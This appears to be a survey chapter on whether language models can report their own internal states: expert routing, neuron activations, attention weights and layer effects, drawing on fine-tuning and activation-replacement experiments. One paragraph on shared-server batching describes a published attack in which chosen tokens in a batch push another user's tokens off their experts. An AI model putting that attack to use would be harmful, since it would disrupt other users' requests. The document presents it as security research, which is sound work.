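In a March 2026 forum post, software developer Jeffrey Shorthill described a test of whether self-referential wording affects routing, though not whether models can report their routing. He compared 30 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a paragraph used "this system" or "a system", and measured how evenly the router spread its scores over the experts. All five models he tested showed a statistically significant difference on at least one of two measures. Changing "a paradox" to "this paradox"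 in texts about other self-referential subjects produced no significant difference, but he ran that control on only one model.

The forum's moderators marked the post as insufficient in quality. Shorthill acknowledges its weaknesses, and he had discarded his first ten experiments after finding that prompt length explained their results. Even if the finding is correct, it is a correlation between wording and routing. The models only processed the prompts and generated no text, so they did not report anything about their routing.

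### How much an outsider can predict

The simplest outside predictor is a table that lists the experts that usually handle each token. Lasy and colleagues compared such tables with a classifier that reads sparse-autoencoder features from the residual stream. They scored both with F1, which combines the share of predicted expert activations that are correct with the share of actual activations that are predicted, and equals 1 for perfect prediction. Always predicting that an expert runs would score about 0.22, since each expert runs on an eighth of the tokens on average.

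| Predictor for GPT-OSS-20B | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current token | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Current and previous token | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Features from the residual stream | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

The tables do best in the early layers, as one would expect if the word itself matters most there. The feature classifier is usually much better, but it reads the model's activations and so is not a text-only observer. (Its poor result in layer 16 probably reflects a bad autoencoder, which also reconstructed the activations least accurately in that layer.)

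RouterInterp, the method Lasy and colleagues named their paper after, turns such features into plain English. A language model is given passages in which a feature is active, some where the expert ran and some where it didn't, and writes a description of when the expert runs. A second model is then given the description and 100 new passages with highlighted tokens, including 15 where the expert ran on those tokens, and judges which passages fit the description.

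The descriptions scored an average F1 of 0.49 on GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 0.30 for a token table and 0.26 for answering "yes" every time. They therefore contain information about the router, but are far from a reliable account of it.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports F1 scores above 0.8 for most experts in three other comparisons, covering OLMoE, ERNIE and Qwen models. Lasy and colleagues explain that the two sets of scores aren't comparable, for two reasons. The earlier evaluation used equal numbers of positive and negative passages, so answering "yes" every time would score 0.67, and it took its passages from the cases in which the expert was most active. On Lasy and colleagues' stricter test, the earlier method scored 0.38 for GPT-OSS-20B.

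Engineers have a practical reason to predict routes. When a model's experts don't all fit into a graphics card's memory, the software can save time by loading the right ones before the router asks for them. Their results range widely, depending on what the predictor may look at:

- A predictor in *ExpertFlow* (2025) that uses token-level features and logs of expert activity beat an existing method by 31 to 37 percentage points on three groups of models. *LayerScope* (2025) mentions another that works from token embeddings and exceeds 90% on Switch-Base-128, an older model, but warns that no single shortcut works well across all layers of newer ones.
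- Tables built from the experts used in earlier layers and at earlier tokens mostly exceed 80% in *A Spatio-Temporal Expert Prefetching Framework for Efficient MoE-based LLM Inference* (2026). They do best on mathematics, where the text follows more regular patterns.
- Feeding an early layer's vector to a later layer's router works only one to three layers ahead, according to *SeqMoE* (2026).
- A lower-precision copy of the whole model, running slightly ahead of the original, predicts its experts with 99.94% accuracy in *OD-MoE* (2025).

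These percentages come from different models and measures, so they can't be ranked against each other. They do show that an observer with only the text and a table is a weak baseline, while an outsider with a copy of the weights is almost impossible to beat. If privileged access means beating outsiders who use no more computation, as Song and colleagues propose, a model can still have an advantage over the copy, because running a second copy takes much more computation than reading a short answer.

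Routes also predict text well. Nuriyev and Kulp trained a network to reconstruct text using only the expert choices of GPT-OSS-20B. It recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages, while a simpler network that saw only one token's route at a time recovered 63.1%. The route therefore contains most of the information in the text, including much of the surrounding context. Because text and route are so closely tied, a self-report could be mostly correct even if the model inferred the route from the text and made no use of the route itself.

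### A test with 128 experts

Qwen3-30B-A3B is convenient for a test because its weights are public and it routes each token to 8 of 128 experts in each of 48 layers. Suppose the test asks about layer 20, which leaves 28 later layers that could use a trace of the route. The model processes a text with one marked token, followed by the question "Which eight experts ran on the marked token in layer 20?"

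Because there are about 1.43 trillion possible sets of experts, the number of correct experts out of eight is a better score than the number of perfect answers. A random guesser gets none right 59%, one right 33%, and two or more right 8% of the time. Its average score is 0.5, and its average over 1,000 independent questions would rarely fall outside 0.46 to 0.54.

A model can't report its experts' numbers without training, so researchers first have to fine-tune it on logged routes. The fine-tuning itself may change the routes, which would make the log wrong. One way to prevent this is to train only a removable set of extra weights, and to switch them on only after the text has ended and the question begins. Researchers then test the model on new texts, including some of a kind that the training examples didn't cover.

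The token-lookup baseline is a table that lists, for each token, the eight experts that handled it most often in the training logs. If the model only matches the table's accuracy, it may have learned only which expert numbers go with which words. Test questions about frequent words in unusual contexts are the most informative, because the table does badly on them.

A model's predictions of its own routes can be compared with those of a second model, which gets the same texts, logs and number of training examples. The second model should be at least as capable as the first, and ideally closely related to it. Even if the first model does better, there would be more than one possible explanation. Singh and colleagues argue that a model can explain its own internals better than another model simply because it already works in its own vector space. In this test, the first model processes the text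 with the same network whose routes it is predicting, while the second has to learn from examples how a different network behaves.

**A forced-expert intervention.** In half of the test cases, the software overrides the router for the marked token in layer 20 and runs eight of the 120 experts that the router rejected. The text stays the same, including the few prewritten words between the marked token and the question. Yoon and colleagues have run alternative expert sets for the same token in this model. Where the model was unsure of the next token, some of these sets predicted it better than the router's choice, so an unusual route need not disrupt the computation.

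Choosing how many experts to replace is difficult because replacing all eight may disturb the model so much that it can't answer properly, while replacing one may leave too little to report. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) compared the effect of removing one expert that the router had selected with the effect of removing a control expert, on 64 prompts per concept. It found no reliable selective drop in performance, possibly because the model compensates for a missing expert. A sensible design would vary the number of experts replaced and include sham cases in which the software forces the experts that the router would have picked anyway.

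Forcing experts in one layer can also change the routing in later layers. According to *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026), at least one later expert set changed in 91.5% of the conditions tested in a Qwen model and 83.5% in a Gemma model. Researchers therefore have to log the routing in every layer. They can also repeat the test with the later expert sets held fixed, as that study did for its own measurements, to see whether a correct report depends on the later changes.

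The scores in this table are invented to illustrate the possible outcomes. Each is an average number of correct experts out of eight. The token table scores 3 and the second model scores 5 throughout.

| Model's score, normal route | Model's score on the forced experts | What it would mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | The model has not learned the numbering, or can't use it |
| 3 | near 0 | It has probably learned a token table |
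| 5 | near 0 | It reads the text about as well as an outsider |
| 6.5 | near 0 | It beats the outsiders, but its report doesn't depend on the route that ran |
| 6.5 | 5 | Its report depends on the route that ran |

The fourth pattern would be the easiest to misread. A model could reach 6.5 by repeating the computation when the question comes and reporting the experts that normally run on such a token. That would beat every outsider in the comparison and could be useful in practice, yet it would be a causal bypass. (The forced scores fall below 0.5 in this case because the model keeps naming the usual experts, which the forced set never includes.)

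In the last pattern, some trace of the forced experts must have reached the answer. This result would not establish a second-order representation in Singh and colleagues' sense, since the fine-tuning may only have linked each expert's typical output to its number. If the model scored 0.5 on the forced experts and no longer named the usual experts either, the intervention probably disrupted the answer, and the researchers would have to try again with fewer replacements.

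In a relational version of the test, the model does not have to give any numbers. The researcher picks two pairs of tokens and asks which pair shared more experts in layer 20. All four tokens are the same word, so the model cannot use word identity to answer. Guessing is right half the time. For the intervention, the researcher forces one token of a pair onto its partner's experts and checks whether the answer changes. A model can take this version without being trained for it, but a failure would be hard to interpret, because the model may have the information and not understand the question.

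### Routes that depend on other people's requests

A server usually processes many users' requests together in a batch. Under standard routing, each token gets its own top experts, regardless of the other requests. But older MoE designs often limited how many tokens an expert could accept per batch, so one user's token could lose its place to another's. *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (2024) demonstrated an attack in which specially chosen tokens in the same batch blocked a victim's token from its preferred experts and caused an error. The attack worked when the limit was 40% of the batch's tokens or lower and failed at 50% or higher. Batch composition can also matter in expert-choice routing, where experts select tokens. *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (2026) notes that versions which select across a batch are sensitive to its composition, which raises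 privacy and safety concerns when customers share a server.

Newer methods make routing depend on the batch to save time. *XShare* (2026) reports that a batch of 32 tokens activates 62% of all experts and a batch of 64 activates 95%, and the hardware must read all of them from memory. XShare therefore selects experts for the batch as a whole. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) guarantees each token its top few experts and fills the remaining slots with experts the batch is already using. *Direct GPU Energy Measurements of Batch-Level Sharing in Mixture-of-Experts and Recurrent Models* (2026) adds a bonus for experts that ran at the previous step, which makes the route depend on earlier batches too.

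If such a server guarantees four of eight experts, for example, other users' requests help decide the remaining four. An observer can't predict those four from the text, or even from the text and the model's weights, without knowing the rest of the batch. A model that repeats the computation when asked about its routing will also get them wrong, because the batch has changed by then. Researchers could use this as an intervention by replaying one text in different batches, logging the routes and checking whether the model's reports change with them.

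### Routes that change between runs

Even standard routing doesn't always choose the same experts for the same text. Nuriyev and Kulp call a route deterministic for a given text apart from "occasional flips" caused by rounding and near ties. Flips are more than occasional when the software changes, as Ma and colleagues found with Qwen3-30B-A3B. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly compared two programs running a model that picks four experts in each of 24 layers. The programs disagreed in an average of 3.69 layers per token, and only 8.0% of tokens had the same experts in every layer. Tokens with more disagreements also had larger differences in their output scores.

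It is less clear how often routes change within a single program. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran the same prompts in different batches and counted the distinct completions. GPT-OSS-20B gave three or four, Qwen3-30B-A3B gave two, and so did Qwen3-14B, which has no experts. The paper didn't record which experts the models used, so changes in routing are only one possible explanation.

This instability would not explain a bad score in the test above. Roughly 10% of router decisions changed in Ma and colleagues' comparison. If each change replaced a single expert, a perfect record of one run would still match the other run on 7.9 out of 8 experts, on average. The instability does make the answer to the relational question uncertain for near ties, because a rerun may reverse it.

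Routing differences between two programs running the same model could serve as a gentler intervention than forcing experts. A researcher would process the same text in both programs, find the tokens whose routes differ, and ask the model about its routing in each run. If the reports depend on the routes that ran, each should match the log of its own run more often than the log of the other. However, experts that swap in a near tie tend to have small routing weights, so the swap may have little effect for the model to report.

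## Attention weights and neuron activations

The forced-expert test is still a proposal, but in October 2026 Tang and colleagues published the same kind of test for smaller parts of the network. They fine-tuned models to report an internal value, such as one neuron's activation, then replaced that value without changing the text and checked whether the report changed to match. After ordinary fine-tuning, the reports looked accurate but mostly did not reflect the replaced value. Training on replaced values largely fixed this, but only for the neurons and layers that the training covered.

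### One model for one value

In each example, the model reads 32 tokens of web text and then an unfinished sentence such as "Neuron 2.1447 at token 'river' has activation of". Here 2 is the layer and 1447 is the neuron's number within it. Tang and colleagues asked about three kinds of value, rotating among four wordings of the question.

| Value | Model | Form of the report | Replacement value in the test | Score |
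| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neuron activation | Llama-3.2-1B | a number | random draw from the neuron's usual range | correlation |
| Attention weight | Llama-3.2-1B | a number from 0 to 1 | random draw from the weights seen in training | correlation |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | Gemma-2-2B | "active" or "inactive" | on at a typical strength, or off | balanced accuracy |

Neurons and attention heads are parts of the network, but sparse-autoencoder features, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge, come from a dictionary that researchers fit to a trained model's activations.

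For neurons and attention weights, a small readout trained together with the model produces the answer by turning the last layer's vector at the end of the question into a number. Tang and colleagues also had some success when the model wrote out the digits, but the readout was more accurate and easier to analyse.

In Llama's feed-forward block, each neuron computes two numbers and passes on their product. The "activation" that the models report in this experiment is only the first number, so the user can't tell how much the neuron contributed, even from a correct report.

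In the main experiments, each fine-tuned model learned to report a single value, such as the activation of neuron 1447 in layer 2 at the last token of the text. For neurons, this took 300,000 training passages. The researchers repeated the procedure for many layers and token positions, producing hundreds of models.

Most users have little interest in attention weights and neuron activations, but these values suit a strict test of self-report because software can set a single neuron's activation to an exact value. A researcher who instead adds a vector for "bread" can't be sure what else the vector does.

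### Accurate reports that ignore the value

Tang and colleagues tested every model in two ways. First, they compared the model's reports with the values that arose naturally in passages it had not seen. In the replacement test, they overwrote the value during the run, let the network continue from there, and compared the report with the new value. For neurons and attention weights, the score is a correlation, where 1 means that reports and true values rise and fall exactly together and 0 means that they are unrelated.

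After ordinary fine-tuning on correct values, the models scored high on untouched text for all three kinds of value and nearly everywhere in the network. Most did badly in the replacement test. Reports on early layers still partly followed the new value when the token was near the end of the text, close to the question, and the correlation reached 0.86 for neurons in layer 2. Scores were at chance for late layers and tokens further back.

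Suppose a neuron's activation is usually 1.5 on names of rivers and 0.1 on other words. A model that has learned to answer "1.5" whenever the question concerns a river will usually be right when the activation is unaltered, but it will still answer "1.5" after researchers set the neuron to 0.4. This error reveals a causal bypass, meaning that the model's answer doesn't depend on the activation it is supposed to report.

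This is clearest in the late layers. Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers, so later tokens have hardly any layers left in which to retrieve a value from the last few and turn it into a report. The models still reported late-layer values well on untouched text, so they must have inferred most of those values from other cues, such as the words themselves or earlier activations.

Models without fine-tuning did much worse. When Tang and colleagues asked for the activation, the model gave a readable number more than 90% of the time, but the numbers were no more accurate than chance in both tests. They also trained linear probes on the unmodified model's activations at the end of the question. The probes predicted natural values to some degree but failed completely on replaced values, even when their training included replaced values.

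For features, the best probe matched the fine-tuned models in balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on active and on inactive cases. But a probe can score well on this measure even when most of its "active" predictions are wrong, because each feature is active on at most 1% of tokens. For example, a probe that catches 90% of the active cases and wrongly labels 20% of the others active has a balanced accuracy of 0.85, although its precision, the share of its "active" predictions that are correct, is only about 0.04. The best probe's precision was also 0.04, compared with 0.69 for ordinary fine-tuning.

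### Fine-tuning changes what the model reports on

Fine-tuning a model to report a neuron can change that neuron, so the recorded values no longer describe the model. To prevent this, Tang and colleagues switched the added weights off while the model read the text and on only for the question. The models still scored about as well on untouched text, but they fell to chance in the replacement test, even for early layers. Training on replaced values didn't help under any settings the researchers tried. They conclude that a pretrained model can't report these values unless training also changes how it processes the token in question.

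The conclusion is somewhat stronger than the evidence, since failing to train a readout doesn't prove that none exists. But the failure is a warning for the routing test with 128 experts, which uses the same safeguard of switching off the added weights during reading. Routing may be an easier target, because an expert is a whole small network and swapping it changes the residual stream far more than changing one neuron does. Even so, if a routing test with this safeguard failed, the safeguard could be the cause.

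When the added weights stay on throughout, the model could report either its current value or the original model's value, which it was trained to report. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) tested this in models that explain their own behaviour. The explanations matched the changed model better than they matched the original when at least 70% of the training labels agreed with the model's current behaviour. At 60% or less, they matched neither well. Tang and colleagues found a much weaker tendency to match the changed model. Their models' reports were slightly closer to the original values overall, but closer to the current values for late layers.

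### Training on replaced values

The remedy is to make the text useless as a guide during part of the training. Tang and colleagues minimise a joint loss, a total error with three terms:

L = w · L_untouched + (1 − w) · L_replaced + β · L_drift

**L_untouched** is the error of the reports on normal text, which is all that ordinary fine-tuning uses.

**L_replaced** is the error when the software has overwritten the value with a random number v and the model is supposed to report v. The text contains no information about v, so the model can reduce this error only by using some effect of the new value.

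L_drift measures how far the fine-tuned model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's. The training program adjusts β from batch to batch to keep the drift near a chosen limit. The researchers left L_drift out for attention weights.

The weight w sets the balance between normal and replaced values. The best settings were 0.01 for neurons, 0.95 for attention weights and 0.9 for features. For neurons, v came from a range ten times as wide as the natural one, to make it hard to ignore. The replacement test used ordinary-sized values, so a model could not have passed just by noticing that a value was unusually large.

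Changing an attention weight takes an extra step, because a head's weights at one token must sum to 1. If the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 and the software sets the middle one to 0.5, it shrinks the other two in proportion, to 0.44 and 0.06. Without this correction, the head would have weights that no softmax can produce.

Joint training greatly improved scores in the replacement test, most in the middle layers and at middle positions. Scores on untouched text were already high and rose slightly. The advantage was larger on text unlike the training data, with a large gap on Bengali web pages, where ordinary fine-tuning did worse, and a small one on English Wikipedia. This supports the argument that reports hold up better in unfamiliar situations when they depend on the value itself.

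The models still had difficulty reporting values from late layers at early positions. For one such target in layer 10, the model scored near the bottom of the scale unless the researchers allowed 30 times the usual drift from the original model. At the usual limit, the fine-tuned models did about as well as the original on four standard benchmarks, but above it they did worse. So a model can sometimes learn to report a late-layer value, but it becomes a noticeably different model in the process.

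The pattern held in larger Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters, and scores stayed flat or fell as the models grew. Tang and colleagues suggest that a single neuron's signal may get lost in the longer vectors of a larger model.

### What carries over to new cases

A useful self-report would have to cover more than one neuron at one position, so Tang and colleagues trained models on several positions, neurons or layers at once.

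Models generalized best to new token positions. Those that had learned to report a layer-4 neuron's activation anywhere in texts of up to 128 tokens could still do so, with declining accuracy, in texts of up to 512. Accuracy declined faster for replaced values than for natural ones. When training covered only the last part of each text, accuracy dropped sharply for earlier tokens. On untouched text, ordinary fine-tuning produced more accurate reports than joint training, so joint training doesn't always improve accuracy there. However, only joint training performed above chance on replaced values.

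The ability to report activations did not transfer between neurons or layers. Models trained on up to 100 neurons in layer 4 could not report 100 others in the same layer, and models trained on every even-numbered layer could not report the odd-numbered ones. Llama-3.2-1B has about 131,000 neurons. With a fixed amount of data, a model could learn to report about ten neurons or two layers, and learning more required more data for each one.

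The names might have been part of the problem, since "N12.241" doesn't indicate what the neuron does. The researchers therefore replaced the numbers of features with short descriptions of their meaning. The models could then report on features they had never been trained on, but when the software switched those features on or off, the reports hardly reflected the change. The descriptions indicated which words to look for, so the models could answer from the text.

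### How the trained models do it

Tang and colleagues also found that training the neuron models changed the feed-forward weights most in the layer that contains the neuron. It changed attention most one layer later, which is the first layer where attention can carry the value to later tokens.

Within the feed-forward block, training barely changed the weights that determine the neuron's activation. It mainly changed the neuron's output weights to the residual stream, and the change was almost perpendicular to its original output. The neuron now writes a second copy of its value in this new direction, where it barely interferes with the original signal. Attention heads in the next layers carry this copy to the end of the question. When the researchers overwrote other neurons, the reports did not change, so the mechanism is specific to its target.

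Training thus built a new connection for one neuron. This explains why the ability does not transfer to other neurons, whose output weights have not changed, and why it disappears when the added weights are switched off during reading.

The researchers also disabled attention heads one at a time to see which reports got worse. Many heads contributed to reports on natural values, and fewer to reports on replaced ones. The two groups overlapped considerably, but some heads important for replaced values were "gating heads", which attend to the token only when its value is unusually large or, in some cases, unusually small.

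This finding complicates the scoring, because Tang and colleagues count a report as faithful if the model does well in both tests, and a model could pass them with two different methods. It could infer natural values from the text and read a value directly only when it stands out. Disabling the heads that matter most for replaced values also made reports on natural values worse, so the models do some direct reading in normal text too. But this hurt those reports less than disabling the heads that matter most for natural values, so the models probably still infer part of the answer.

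### Doubts about the test

A report might fail the replacement test for reasons other than bypass. When someone disables a component, later components often compensate for it. If this self-repair cancels the effect of a replaced value before the report, the test underestimates how much the report depends on that value. Tang and colleagues suggest freezing the later components during the test.

A single neuron may also be the wrong unit for a model to report on. If the network stores a piece of information across many neurons, overwriting one changes only a fragment of it, and a report on that neuron reveals little about the information. The researchers admit that their standard may be too strict in both respects.

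Tang and colleagues also concede that one could call the trained mechanism "simply a 'probe'". On that description, training connects one neuron to a readout, and the model reports the neuron's value without representing it *as* its own state. This would not count as introspection if low-level states are excluded, as Song and colleagues suggest. Tang and colleagues accept that they have not tested for second-order representation. To test for it, they propose harder tasks, such as comparing the importance of two features, which would require the model to read both values and then use them.

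They say that their results neither support nor refute privileged access in models without fine-tuning. In the replacement test, an outsider who sees only the text can by design do no better than chance, so the jointly trained models clearly use information that such an outsider lacks. An outsider with access to the model's internals can get that information by using software to log the neuron during the run. This takes very little extra computation, so the trained report is an inefficient way to get the same number.

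Tang and colleagues did not include the obvious control for untouched text, a second model trained on the same passages and recorded values. This second model would probably score well too, since ordinary fine-tuning scored well on such text largely through bypass.

### What other models know about attention

For attention, another study gives a good idea of how much an outsider can know. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, compared 67 open models with between 0.27 and 117 billion parameters, including several MoE models. They ran 850 documents through each and calculated how much attention every token received in total:

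a(s) = (1/Z) Σₕ Σₜ A(h, s, t) · v(h, s)

Here A(h, s, t) is the attention weight that head h at token t puts on token s, v(h, s) is the length of the vector that the head copies from s, and Z makes the totals sum to 1. They then removed the effect of position and compared how two models ranked the parts of a document.

| Comparison | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- |
| One model and the average of the others, same document | 0.87 |
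| One model and the average of the others, different documents | 0.02 |
| Two models, same document | 0.76 |
| A base model and its instruction-tuned version | 0.97 |
| Two models that differ in developer, data and tokenizer | 0.76 |

Which words receive attention therefore depends mostly on the text. If a model correctly identifies the words it attended to most, that is almost no evidence of self-knowledge, because an unrelated model could have computed nearly the same ranking. Even without looking at any model's attention, Maiorca and colleagues could predict part of the ranking from the words' grammatical role, spelling, frequency, predictability and position. Together these properties reached 0.52, and grammatical role was the most useful.

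Maiorca and colleagues found a different pattern when they calculated each individual head's share of a model's total attention. Within a model, these shares barely changed from one set of documents to another (0.99), but models with different architectures agreed much less (0.37, comparing heads at similar depths). An outsider therefore can't infer the shares from an unrelated model. But they are so stable that a developer could teach them to a model as fixed facts, and it would recite them correctly whatever text it had just read. A question that tests self-report therefore has to be about a particular head on a particular text.

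A head's role in one model is a poor guide to the role of the same-numbered head in another, even a closely related one. As with experts, the numbering is arbitrary, and the way work is divided among heads also varies between training runs. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) examined ten versions of Pythia-160m, a model with 144 heads, that differ only in the random seed. One task was to continue sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". All ten versions were between 91% and 99% accurate, but they differed in how many heads were needed to carry the answer. Two versions needed one head, four needed two, and three needed three. In the remaining version, the smallest sufficient group the search found had five heads. The best single head carried the answer on 99.4% of prompts in one version and on 23.6% in another.

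*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) concludes from this kind of instability that researchers shouldn't treat a circuit found in one model as an explanation of the task until they have found it again in models retrained from different random starting values. For the same reason, an observer model that reports on another model's heads needs training examples from that model.

### Attention weight and influence on the answer

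A user who asks a model "Which words did you use?" usually wants to know which words affected the answer, not their attention weights. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) defines a word's influence as how much removing it lowers the probability of the model's answer.

In one of their examples, Phi-3.5-mini was given a report on an American football game and asked how long kicker Neil Rackers' shortest field goal was. It correctly answered 21 yards, and added in a second sentence that his three field goals measured 27, 21 and 25 yards. While the model wrote the second sentence, head 4 in layer 19 attended mainly to those three numbers in the report. Two other heads attended to parts of the text that seem unrelated. When the researchers averaged the weights of all heads, a seemingly arbitrary token had the highest score.

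Averaging works tolerably for some models and badly for others, including Phi-3.5-mini. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore give each head its own coefficient:

influence of passage s ≈ Σₕ θₕ · Aₕ(s)

where Aₕ(s) is the attention that head h pays to the passage while the model writes the answer, and θₕ is the coefficient. To find the coefficients, they took 2,000 examples, removed random parts of the text 32 times in each, and measured how the probability of the answer changed. On new examples, the weighted sum predicted the effect of removals about as well as methods that carry out dozens of removals for every answer.

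Attention weights thus contain a good deal of information about influence, but using it requires knowing the coefficients, which differ between models. In Phi-3.5-mini, the most useful heads are mainly in the middle layers, while in Llama-3.1-8B they are spread throughout the model. Even if a model reported all its attention weights perfectly, the user would still have to work out which heads mattered.

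Attention weights can also mislead because, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out, the model uses attention to score all the candidate words. If it gives "cat" and "dog" almost equal probability, it probably attends to the evidence for both, although only one appears in the answer. They also cite earlier work in which researchers could often change attention weights substantially with little effect on the output.

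A word can also influence later tokens that don't attend to it directly. In "Anna moved to Oslo. She likes it there", the token "it" may already carry information from "Oslo", and later tokens can get that information from "it". *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) measures influence by setting the attention to an earlier passage to zero and rescaling the rest. The paper notes that this only approximates removing the passage, because the passages in between were computed with it present.

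Maiorca and colleagues measured how strongly Qwen2.5-0.5B's output scores react to a slight change in a token's input vector, and compared this with the attention the token received. The rank correlation was 0.64 when they counted both the attention weights and the length of the copied vectors, and 0.53 when they counted only the weights. Because attention only partly tracks a token's influence, researchers who want to check a model's claim that "21" mattered most have to remove or change "21" and see what happens to the answer.

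## Which layers and which words changed the answer

Testing thoroughly which words or layers mattered for an answer takes many extra runs of the model. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained language models to predict the results of these tests. They call the model under study the target and the model that answers questions about it the explainer. The explainer can be a copy of the target or a different model, which lets them test the "privileged access hypothesis" that models trained to explain their own computations do so more accurately than other models trained to explain them.

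The training changes only the explainer. When a model "explains itself" in these experiments, a fine-tuned copy describes the original, whose behaviour stays fixed.

### Swapped layers and removed hints

Activation patching means overwriting activations in one run with activations from another. Suppose Qwen3-8B reads "Paris is the capital of", followed by a list of permitted answers, and picks "France". The researchers replace "Paris" with "Rome", run the model again, and record the activations at "Rome". Then they rerun the Paris text, but at the token "Paris" they replace the residual stream in some layers with the values recorded at "Rome". If the model now answers "Italy", the activations in those layers at that token affected the answer.

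To get enough cases in which the answer changed, Li and colleagues swapped vectors in several layers at once. They divided Qwen's 36 layers into four blocks of nine, averaged the nine recorded vectors in each block, and inserted the average throughout that block. The explainer must predict whether inserting the vector into a given block at a given token would change the output, and to what. It receives the text, the layers, the token and the vector, which is fed in as if it were a word.

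The experiment on words used multiple-choice exam questions with an added line such as "Hint: The answer is B". The explainer sees the question with the hint and has to predict how the target's answer would change if the hint were removed. Running the target again without the hint shows whether the prediction is correct.

An exact match requires the explainer to get both parts right, whether the answer changes and what it is afterwards.

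| Target | Explainer | Layer swap, exact match | Hint removal, exact match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 63.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 41.7% | 56.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 3.2% | 8.1% |

Each model explains itself better than the other model explains it, by 7 to 25 percentage points. Without training, the models can hardly do either task. Untrained Qwen predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, when removal actually changed it on two-thirds of the test questions. (Models also tend to leave such hints out of their written reasoning.)

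### Describing what a vector stands for

Li and colleagues also trained explainers to describe which inputs activate a sparse-autoencoder feature, given the feature's vector. For a feature that responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description would be "city names". Such a description covers what the feature means in general, so even a perfect one doesn't show whether the feature was active in a particular run.

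With Llama-3.1-8B as the target, the trained copy of Llama beat every baseline, including one that copied the description of the most similar feature in the training data. Its descriptions also beat the reference descriptions it was trained on, in a test where a second model used each description to predict where the feature would be active. Many of the reference descriptions were poor. For example, one labelled a feature for phrases like "rather than" as technical terms about computing.

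Self-explanation also needed far less data. After training on 0.8% of the features, Llama reached between 71% and 89% of its final scores on four measures. Qwen3-8B, trained to describe the same Llama features, reached between 24% and 66% of its own, lower, final scores. Li and colleagues estimate that self-explanation needs about a hundredth as much data as the copying baseline for comparable results. This helps in practice because good descriptions take a lot of resources to produce.

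### Relatives do as well as the model itself

The feature results fit the privileged access hypothesis less well when the comparison includes models closely related to the target. Llama-3-8B, an earlier release with the same architecture and very similar training, described Llama-3.1-8B's features about as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself did. The instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B scored a few points lower, and Qwen3-8B and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored considerably lower.

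The instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B described Gemma-2-9B's features better than Gemma-2-9B itself did. A language model graded how closely each description matched the reference. The instruction-tuned version scored 57% and Gemma-2-9B scored 43%, while Llama-3.1-8B scored 34%, barely more than the copying baseline. Li and colleagues suggest that the gains from instruction tuning outweighed the slight difference in activations between the two Gemma models.

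An explainer's success depended largely on how similar its activations were to the target's. When Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B read the same text, their activations have a similarity of 97%, compared with 0.1% for Qwen3-8B. Llama-3.1-70B's vectors are also twice as long, so it needs a learned conversion to read the smaller model's vectors. Li and colleagues first started this conversion from random values, then repeated the training with one they had already fitted to match the two models' activations. The 70B model's scores rose by 14% on features and to 2.7 times their previous level on whole activation vectors, so a poor conversion had caused much of its deficit.

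### What the explainers rely on

In the layer-swap and feature tasks, the researchers give the explainer the internal vector it has to interpret, so it doesn't have to retrieve anything from its own processing. A user who asks a chatbot which layers mattered has no such vector to give it. These two tasks therefore test whether a model can interpret a piece of its own activity, but not whether it can find that piece itself.

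The layer-swap scores depend little on the vector. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B separately without it, the model still predicted 59.9% of its own results exactly, more than Llama-3.1-8B did with the vector. One likely reason is that the swap has no effect in about half of the cases, so the correct response is the target's usual answer. A copy of the target can find that answer by answering the question itself.

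Another reason is that the location of a swap is a good clue to whether it changes the answer. In the training data for Llama-3.1-8B, overwriting the last token of the subject ("Paris") in the first eight layers changed the answer in 92% of cases. In the last eight layers it did so in 36%, presumably because later tokens had already picked up the information. Li and colleagues balanced the data so that about half of all swaps changed the answer, but the split remained uneven for individual combinations of token and block.

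A simple lookup table can exploit this. For each kind of token in each block of layers, it predicts whichever outcome was more common in training, treating all answer options other than the original answer as one kind of token. The published counts imply that such a table would get an F1 of about 0.74 on whether the answer changes, averaged over the "changed" and "unchanged" cases. Llama scored 0.775 on its own swaps with the vector and 0.739 without it, and Qwen scored 0.751 on Llama's swaps. The explainers also have to name the new answer, which the table can't do, but they are hardly better than the table at predicting whether a block mattered.

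Leaving out the layer number didn't lower scores, and Qwen's rose slightly, to 65.0%. A separately trained explainer worked out the layers and the token from the vector and the text 98.7% of the time, so the number was redundant. In the feature task, a false layer number also had little effect on the descriptions.

Hint removal is different because the explainer receives only text, which doesn't include the target's answer to the question with the hint. To get an exact match, the explainer has to know what the target would answer without the hint, including any mistakes, and whether the hint changes that answer. A copy of the target can work out both by repeating the computation, whereas Llama has to learn Qwen's mistakes from examples. This would explain why the gap is largest on this task, at 25 points. The task therefore tests whether a model can predict its own behaviour, and provides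 little evidence about its access to internal steps.

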